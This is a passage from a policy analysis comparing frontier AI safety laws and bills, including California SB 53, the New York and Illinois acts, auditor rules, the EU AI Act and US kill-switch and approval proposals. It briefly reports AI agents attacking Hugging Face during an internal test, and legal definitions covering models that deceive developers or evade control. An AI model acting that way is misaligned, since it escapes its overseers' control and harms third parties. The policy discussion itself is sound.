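- At least once a year, they review the framework. If they change it materially, they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.
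- By the time they release a new model, they publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. A system card that contains this information is enough.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models.
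- Within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", they report it to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and give a reason. Such disclosure was previously voluntary.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk determines how much misuse it covers. It defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition applies only if the model also does one of three things: provides expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft "with no meaningful human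 oversight"; or evades the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause is clearly about misuse. The cyber clause excludes attacks in which a criminal closely directs the agent, because that direction is human oversight. The GTG-1002 campaign, in which people stepped in at only a few decision points, would be a borderline case even if it had caused enough damage. An ordinary ransomware attack on a hospital would fall far below the $1 billion threshold. SB 53 therefore leaves out most of the AI-assisted crime that the FBI and security companies have reported.

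The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower still. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It also covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, but only if this kills or injures somebody. A thief could therefore copy a frontier model's weights without triggering the 15-day reporting deadline. This omission is strange, since a warning is most useful before anyone gets hurt.

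The law protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer who discovers the same danger but isn't responsible for assessing or managing risk must rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law.

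Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is 0.005 percent of annual revenue. The money alone would not deter such a company, although a court judgment that it had misled the public about catastrophic risk might. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish a shorter transparency report, but the penalty does not apply to them.

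### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), examines how California is putting SB 53 into practice. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Singer and colleagues call it a critical first step and think more steps should follow.

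According to their assessment, the state still had to decide after a year which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They also want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of the contributors have since taken jobs that give them an interest in these decisions. One writer has moved to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers to OpenAI.

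The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why incident reporting is a concern, because it is doubtful that SB 53 required OpenAI to report it. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The incident would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, which a lawyer could argue either way. OpenAI disclosed its role anyway, but the law might have allowed another developer to keep quiet about a similar incident.

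SB 53 was in force in February 2026, when safety experts accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. The law requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the attorney general could have asked a court to settle the dispute. The published summary of Singer and colleagues' report mentions no lawsuit or penalty in the law's first year. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual figures on reported incidents, without naming companies. These figures should give outsiders their first idea of how often developers use the reporting system.

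### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds that the three state laws are very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires audits.

New York's law is stricter than California's in several small ways. The New York State Senate's text of the amended act requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their framework, while California requires only a description. Developers must disclose an incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California, as Pozza, Scott and White note. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation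 and $3 million for each later one.

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers business names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registering a company than to getting a drug approved. A developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). For a company with $500 million in revenue, a full year's delay would cost less than a tenth of one percent of sales.

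Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026 after the state's House passed it by 110 votes to 0. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, the first such requirement in any state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, and only the attorney general can pursue them (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

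A new law will require developers in Illinois to report incidents to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law strengthens internal whistleblower channels and stops local governments from regulating AI.

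The audit has someone other than the developer check the developer's compliance. Under SB 53, a company reports on its own compliance, and officials have to suspect a falsehood before they can pursue it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift from transparency to verification. An auditor who can see test records might notice that a developer promised to test each model with refusals turned off but left them on for the latest one. The auditor would still be checking the developer's conduct against a framework that the developer wrote.

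### Choosing and paying an auditor

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary mark of quality for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register that many auditors will have to join. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization, backed the two bills as complementary.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider an applicant's technical staff, its methods for assessing risk, and its independence from the companies it assesses. AI companies will help set the standards, because the agency's working groups must include engineers from competing companies as well as safety experts. In a lawsuit over harm caused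 by a model, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

AB 1405 applies to anyone who sells audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, these auditors must register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not audit their own work, and for 12 months they may not assign someone to audit a former employer if that person had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit. Their reports must list any deficiencies, matters they could not assess, and gaps in the access they received. Disclosing access gaps is useful because a report that finds no deficiencies is weak evidence if the company withheld many of its records.

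The state doesn't assess the quality of the auditors it registers. An applicant supplies its contact details, certifications, working methods and a service description of up to 500 words, and the state publishes them with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. AB 1405 also became weaker as it moved through the legislature. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version only prevents individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit.

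Neither law has the state choose the auditor or pay for the audit. Suppose a developer in Illinois gets bids from three audit firms in 2028 and hires one for $2 million. The auditor finds that the developer skipped two promised tests, and the developer has to explain this to the attorney general. In 2029 the developer can hire one of the other firms instead. If it does, everyone in the market will know that the first firm lost its client for reporting the skipped tests.

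SB 813 allows a designated auditor to accept market rates but not a fee that depends on the result, and AB 1405 provides that reasonable pay is not by itself a conflict of interest. In Illinois, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report are due within 30 days, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*. These rules stop a company from paying for a particular finding, but they can't remove the auditor's incentive to please a company that might hire it again. New York's oversight office partly addresses this problem by charging each developer a share of the office's costs without letting developers choose who supervises them. A state could fund audits in the same way and assign the auditors itself.

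Auditors can depend on a developer for model credits as well as fees. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article published by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in model credits that OpenAI provided free. METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A small nonprofit could hardly have paid that amount itself, and a developer that offers free credits can decline to offer them next time.

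### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American laws because it requires developers to reduce risk, not just to follow their own plans for doing so. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53, regardless of the developer's revenue. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

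The developer of a model with systemic risk has four main duties. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user would, and assess and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect both the model and the computers that hold it. These duties apply whether the model is open-weight or closed.

Because the Act gives little detail on what counts as compliance, the Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can choose to sign it to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model, and does not proceed while the risk is above that level. It gives the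 AI Office a detailed report by the time of release and normally brings in independent evaluators. The deadline for an initial incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to property. Signatories must report a theft of model weights within five days even if no one is hurt, which SB 53 does not require.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means.

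The duties began in August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

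For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 percent is €600 million, so the percentage sets the limit. The €15 million figure sets the limit only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. No fine has become public in the first four months. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear a reply, so a fine this soon would have been surprising.

### How the laws compare

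| Law | Who is covered | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | As in California, in more detail; report incidents within 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |
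| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | As in California, plus an annual audit; report incidents within 72 hours | Independent auditor; emergency management agency; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state designation | Show expertise and independence; report annually | Government Operations Agency | Loss of designation | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
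| California AB 1405 | Auditors of AI controls needed under state law | Register; meet independence rules | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | January 1, 2029 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

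### A dangerous test result

Suppose that on March 1, 2028, a large developer finds that its unreleased model gives people with basic training expert-level help in making a known biological weapon. The company plans to release the model in America and Europe on May 1. Only the company's staff have used it so far.

In California the company has no incident to report, because nobody has been harmed and a test result alone doesn't meet the definition. It must still follow its framework. If it assesses the danger as a risk from internal use, perhaps because an employee could misuse the model, the Office of Emergency Services should get a confidential summary within about three months. Otherwise the state may not learn of the finding until the company publishes its transparency report on May 1, and the company can redact details that would endanger the public.

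Under SB 53, the legality of the release itself depends on the company's own framework. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million if the framework promises strong safeguards for such a model and the company releases it without them, but the law does not prohibit the release if the framework allows it with a simple filter.

The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would not make the company report any sooner, because they also start with an incident. In Illinois, an auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework. If the audit took place in December, it would come about seven months after the release.

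The EU's rules would affect the company's plans earlier. The AI Office should already know about the model, because the company had to give notice when training passed the threshold. The company must reduce the risk regardless of what its framework allows. If it has signed the code, it must also hold the model back until the risk is acceptable by its own criteria, and give the AI Office its report by May 1. The Commission could then ask for more information, test the model or order changes. But a signatory could wait until the release to deliver its report, so officials might have no time to examine the finding beforehand.

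None of these laws requires the company to warn those who would have to respond to an attack, such as public health agencies. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a coordinated disclosure system for this situation in 2024.

The reporting deadlines apply once the harm has happened. If someone used the released model to kill 60 people, the company would have 72 hours to report in New York and Illinois, 10 days under the EU's code, and 15 days in California. California and Illinois would require a report within 24 hours if the incident still put lives in imminent danger.

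### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly object that disclosure laws may produce paperwork without improving safety, and may even penalize developers for making specific commitments. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to a classifier that catches 95 percent of weapons questions, while a rival's framework commits it to "appropriate safeguards". If both release models with classifiers that catch 94 percent, only the first has clearly broken the law, and its lawyers will probably advise it to use vaguer wording in future.

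New York's demand for detail should help a little. A bill introduced and sent to committee there in May 2026 would go further by having the state's new office set minimum standards for frameworks, according to Legilist's *S 10456* (2026). Until such a law passes, the American laws will constrain developers that make specific promises more than developers that don't. Defenders reply that the laws are meant to gather evidence for better rules, which is reasonable if someone then writes those rules. The EU's direct duty to reduce risk is a stronger answer, though its value depends on how well the Commission enforces it.

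The worry that disclosure could help attackers is easier to answer. SB 53 lets developers redact whatever they must to protect public safety, cybersecurity, national security or trade secrets, and it exempts incident reports from public records requests. The greater risk is that companies will redact too much. But they must explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years, so an official who suspects a company of hiding something embarrassing can ask for the unredacted version.

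Businesses also object to the burden of complying with several regimes at once. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports critics' fears that the requirements could inhibit innovation. One serious incident could require a company to file three state reports and one with the EU, on different schedules. But a company can meet all three state deadlines by working to the shortest, and one system card can satisfy much of the disclosure. SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, if one is adopted. Most of the duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford a compliance department. The burden would become more serious if many more states passed laws that differed in substance. Supporters of federal preemption, in which federal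 law overrides state law, often cite this prospect.

Audits are the hardest of these requirements to put into practice. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that an earlier draft of AB 1405 was "premature" because the field lacked objective standards and ways to judge auditors' quality, according to Citizen Portal. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, compared the auditors to those who check companies' financial statements. That comparison is somewhat too favorable, because accountants have detailed, widely shared rules for what correct accounts look like, and nobody has written comparable rules for a safe model.

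A competent outside auditor can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised, kept the records and followed its own rules for approving a release. Illinois law mostly requires this kind of check. Experts still disagree on the scientific question of whether the tests were good enough to detect a dangerous ability, and an auditor who claims to answer it with confidence could do more harm than good.

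There may not be much time to develop standards. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Illinois's audits begin in January 2028. California's criteria for verification organizations are due the same month, and its register opens a year later. The first auditors will therefore have to work out many of their own methods, and their clients can replace them the following year.

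## Proposals to let government block or shut down a model

None of the three state laws lets an official stop a release, though audits that begin in Illinois in 2028 will check whether developers keep their own promises. The EU's AI Act lets a regulator order a model off the market. Bills in Congress would give the US government comparable powers, either by making developers wait for a review before releasing a model or by letting officials shut one down afterwards. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none of them had become law by late November 2026.

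### Advance approval and emergency shutdown

Under advance approval, a developer has to wait for the government before it can release a model. Anyone drafting such a rule has to settle five points:

- the trigger, meaning which models need approval
- the evidence the developer has to hand over, and who has to prove what
- the deadline for a decision
- the default, meaning what happens if the agency misses the deadline
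- the appeal, including who can overturn a refusal and how quickly.

The effectiveness of a power to block a model can depend on the default, meaning what happens if the government does not act in time. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so delays at the agency keep good drugs off the market. Companies planning a large merger also have to notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, but they can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court. If officials are slow, harmful mergers go through.

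Under an emergency shutdown power, a developer can release a model without government approval, and the government has to act if something goes wrong. Harmless models are not delayed. But a shutdown order may come after the harm has begun, and it also cuts off everyone who relies on the model, including security teams. The experts who objected when the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June made this complaint.

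The older proposals in Congress relied on government approval. A framework supported by Senator Mitt Romney would have required developers to notify an oversight body before training a frontier model and to get a license before releasing it, according to Government Technology's *Congressional Framework Would Address Extreme AI Risks*. A later bill, from December 2024, would have set up a federal review office and prohibited companies from deploying risky models. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists the bill as defunct.

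### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. It would make a government review, which is voluntary under Executive Order 14409, a condition of release. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes the process:

1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
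2. Before a covered model's first release, or its deployment after a substantial modification, the developer gives the NSA access to it. The developer also hands over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.
3. Reviewers look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
4. The review lasts 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30.
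5. The developer can generally deploy the model only if it carries out the NSA's recommendations.
6. If the government fails to finish in time, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

Suppose a developer gives the NSA access to a model on March 1, 2027, and the agency takes the full 60 days, until April 30. If the NSA recommends a stronger biological classifier on April 20, the developer will normally have to install it before launch. But if the NSA is still testing when April 30 ends, the developer can release the model on May 1, even if early results look alarming.

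This default protects developers from an agency that fails to act on an application, and it gives the NSA a reason to hurry. But the law's effectiveness would depend on the NSA's testing staff, who might receive several models in the same month. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) raises the same concern about a review that OpenAI proposed in June, which could not block a release and would lapse if the agency was late. An overworked agency might also recommend every safeguard it can think of because it has no time to find out which ones the model needs.

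The rule on modifications could cause more trouble than the rule on new models. Developers change their models often, and a broad definition of "substantial" would restart the waiting period each time, perhaps even for a change that fixed a weakness in the safeguards.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, under rules that the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue within 90 days.

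*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, at US cloud prices. If an operator offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. This revenue test could leave a large gap, because a model released this month has no revenue from last year. Even the biggest developer's newest system might fall outside the bill for its first months, unless regulators counted it as a version of an older one.

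An operator would have 15 days to report a covered incident to DHS. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, DHS could order the company to slow the system down or shut it off. Fines could reach $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day if the company ignored an emergency order. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, or about $55 million a day, the higher fine could take more than a third of daily revenue. California's SB 53, by comparison, caps fines at $1 million per violation.

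The bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems offered to third parties. Excluding tests makes some sense, since testers try to provoke dangerous behavior and should not have to report every success. But the Hugging Face breach began inside an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill probably would not cover the event that inspired it. Its sponsors could fix this by covering any test in which a model affects someone else's computers.

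A shutdown is also an imprecise response to deliberate misuse. If a gang is using a model to attack hospitals, the developer can usually close the gang's accounts without cutting off other customers. An order to shut down the whole system makes sense mainly when the developer can't find the attackers or won't act.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would put disclosure, audits and emergency orders into one federal law. Like SB 53, it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its requirements would increase with the developer's revenue and AI spending. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a framework and pay for an annual audit.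 Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization, which could see unredacted records at any time.

The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough, as well as whether the developer keeps its own promises. Under the benchmark in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

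The bill does not require approval before release. The Secretary of Commerce could instead suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how this would work. For example:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 1 | The verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
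| By June 4 | It refers the matter to the Secretary, within the 72-hour limit |
| June 5 | The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination |
| July 20 | The provisional order expires after 45 days, and the Secretary replaces it with a final order based on a written finding |
| October 18 | The final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding |

The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger was too imminent. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then challenge the order in the federal courts in Washington. Each order would state the conditions for lifting it. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful defiance would be a crime.

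These protections matter because the procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. If the procedure had been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have argued that the administration should have used it instead of export controls, although officials might have replied that they acted on other grounds.

The government could issue an order only if a single incident threatened more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, a high threshold that SB 53 also uses. A model that helped criminals lock the computers of one hospital after another would probably not qualify. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, observes that the government would learn a lot under the bill but could act only on large events. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, and three of the four kinds of reportable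 incident require no harm. One of those is theft of a model's weights, which SB 53 covers only if someone gets hurt.

### The dispute over preemption

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI. The bill grew out of a June draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan had already faced significant pushback over that idea, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

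Supporters of preemption argue that a company selling one model everywhere should have one set of rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls a patchwork of state regulation costly, confusing and self-defeating, and argues that a federal law must preempt state laws to be useful. So far the state laws are similar enough that the cost seems modest.

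Opponents fear that Congress would trade strong state laws for a weak federal one. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. States can also respond faster. In November, a panel advising Governor Newsom recommended that California officials be able to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The three areas in the federal bill do not clearly include this power, so a court might have to decide whether it survived.

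On November 19, Trahan released a revised outline that would preempt only weaker state laws and keep more protective ones, "to create a federal floor". Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. The change gives up most of what companies wanted from preemption. A developer that obeys the federal law would probably already satisfy most of the weaker state laws, and the stricter laws, which are more expensive to comply with, would remain. The revision may therefore win over Democrats such as Lieu, who has said he would reject federal standards that act as a ceiling, but lose Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes.

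### The Senate draft and resident examiners

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a stronger bill. It would give developers a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to try to prevent catastrophic risks when they design a product. It would also let the government stop a developer from releasing a model the government judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays these terms from a Reuters report based on Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The draft would also override state AI laws.

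Three senators led the talks: Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify models, and who would do the testing was a main point of dispute. A duty of care would differ from a block because a developer can breach it even if no official has examined the model beforehand.

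*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned document dated November 17, 2026, takes its approach from nuclear and biological safety. It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies agree within six months on a common scale of hazard levels for AI models. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would come with required safeguards. A developer could then no longer revise its own threshold shortly before a model reached it, as Anthropic did in May with its threshold for novel weapons.

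The framework would also place teams of federal examiners inside the companies with the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models during development, but would not oversee content moderation or business decisions. The precedents are federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon's stationing of staff in its contractors' factories. A resident examiner could notice during training that a company had skipped a test, whereas a reviewer with 30 days before the launch would have to trust the company's records. The risk is that examiners who work beside the same people for years adopt their views. The framework proposes no explicit power to block a release, and it describes penalties mainly for AI used in defense.

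### Prospects after the November elections

The elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Main power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA review before release | Before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees |
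| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS orders to slow or shut down a system | Before the House Homeland Security Committee; Lieu wants it passed before January 3 |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department emergency orders | Trahan is revising it, possibly without Obernolte |
| Senate draft | Power to block a release | Negotiators had published no text when the terms leaked in September |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Hazard scale and resident examiners | A policy outline, not a bill |

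The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on November 18, which gives his bill an influential advocate. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda and much of their influence over the draft.

Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take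 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on preemption or on which core ideas a final law should contain. Wiblin sees some signs that kill switches and mandatory incident reports could attract veto-proof majorities. Mandatory approval seems less likely to, because it would restrict companies much more.

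On November 30, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would include independent safety tests and let the government block models found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He also wanted to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to train its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

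### Dean Ball's case for private verification

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and later joined the Foundation for American Innovation, opposes both licensing and nationalization. He made his case in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, after Anthropic announced Mythos. He accepts that models like Mythos are dangerous and that leaving the industry alone is unlikely to work. But he also thinks they are the next important kind of business software and that the economy needs to adopt them quickly.

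He argues that a government takeover would cut developers off from the world's capital and talent. Foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies, and a secret government project might be unable to employ them. Taxpayers would also have to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for data centers. No bill described here proposes nationalization, so this part of his argument concerns a more distant possibility.

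Ball's objections to an FDA-style license are more relevant. He doubts that one agency could assess every risk from a general-purpose technology, expects the industry and its opponents to put political pressure on it, and thinks a license would concentrate too much power. The American AI Security Act partly avoids the problem of scope, because reviewers would consider only a short list of threats. The act does little about political pressure. The administration had a public feud with Anthropic in February and restricted its newest models in June, and an official who can block releases could use that power to punish a company over an unrelated matter. A right to a prompt hearing, with the burden of proof on the government, would make that harder.

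Instead of licensing, Ball would make state-style transparency rules national and fund CAISI and other agencies to run specialized tests. Private organizations such as METR would then inspect developers to check their claims about safeguards, and could also answer questions from federal officials. This would use expertise that the government lacks, and several competing inspectors would be harder for an administration to control than one agency.

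Critics have several answers, although few address Ball directly. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, who might otherwise stop working with them. ARI's blueprint (2026) reverses Ball's order. The government would first set binding standards and have its own examiners check compliance. It would bring in accredited private verifiers only once there was a robust market that could resist capture by the industry.

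There is evidence for Ball's diagnosis, at least. Brundage (2026), who founded one of the groups that Ball recommends, wrote with many co-authors that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. But private verification cannot stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. An inspector could confirm that everything a developer has published is true, including a test showing that its model substantially helps people make a biological weapon, and the developer could still release it. The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches by letting a private verifier report the danger and giving the government the power to order the model blocked or shut down.

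### What drug and nuclear regulators can measure

Supporters of requiring government approval for frontier models often compare the models with drugs or nuclear plants, which companies cannot sell or run without permission. But regulators can measure things about drugs and nuclear plants that nobody can yet measure about a model.

A drug regulator considers one product, at a stated dose, for a stated disease, and the manufacturer tests it by comparing patients who are given the drug with patients who aren't. The equivalent test for misuse of a model would be an uplift trial like the one in biology, which would barely fit into the 60 days that the American AI Security Act allows. Attackers also spend months looking for ways to make a model more harmful, which patients don't do with a drug.

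Biosafety levels are a better precedent for an AI hazard scale than nuclear safety measures, because experts assign biosafety levels by judging the pathogen and the planned work, without calculating an exact probability. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor's core will be damaged from records of how often pumps and valves fail. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which an inspector can check. Training computation is as easy to count, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do. A scale based on expert judgment would probably sort the most and least dangerous models correctly, with continuing disagreement about those in between.

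Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares today's models with the airplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of accidents, research and rules to make safe, and reports little expectation that anyone can certify a model as safe. But a government doesn't need to certify safety to block a release. Testers who get working instructions for a weapon out of a model in an afternoon have strong evidence of danger, while 30 days of failed attempts are only weak evidence of safety. This difference favors rules that allow a release unless officials can show a specific danger over rules that require the developer to prove there is none.

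### The two errors

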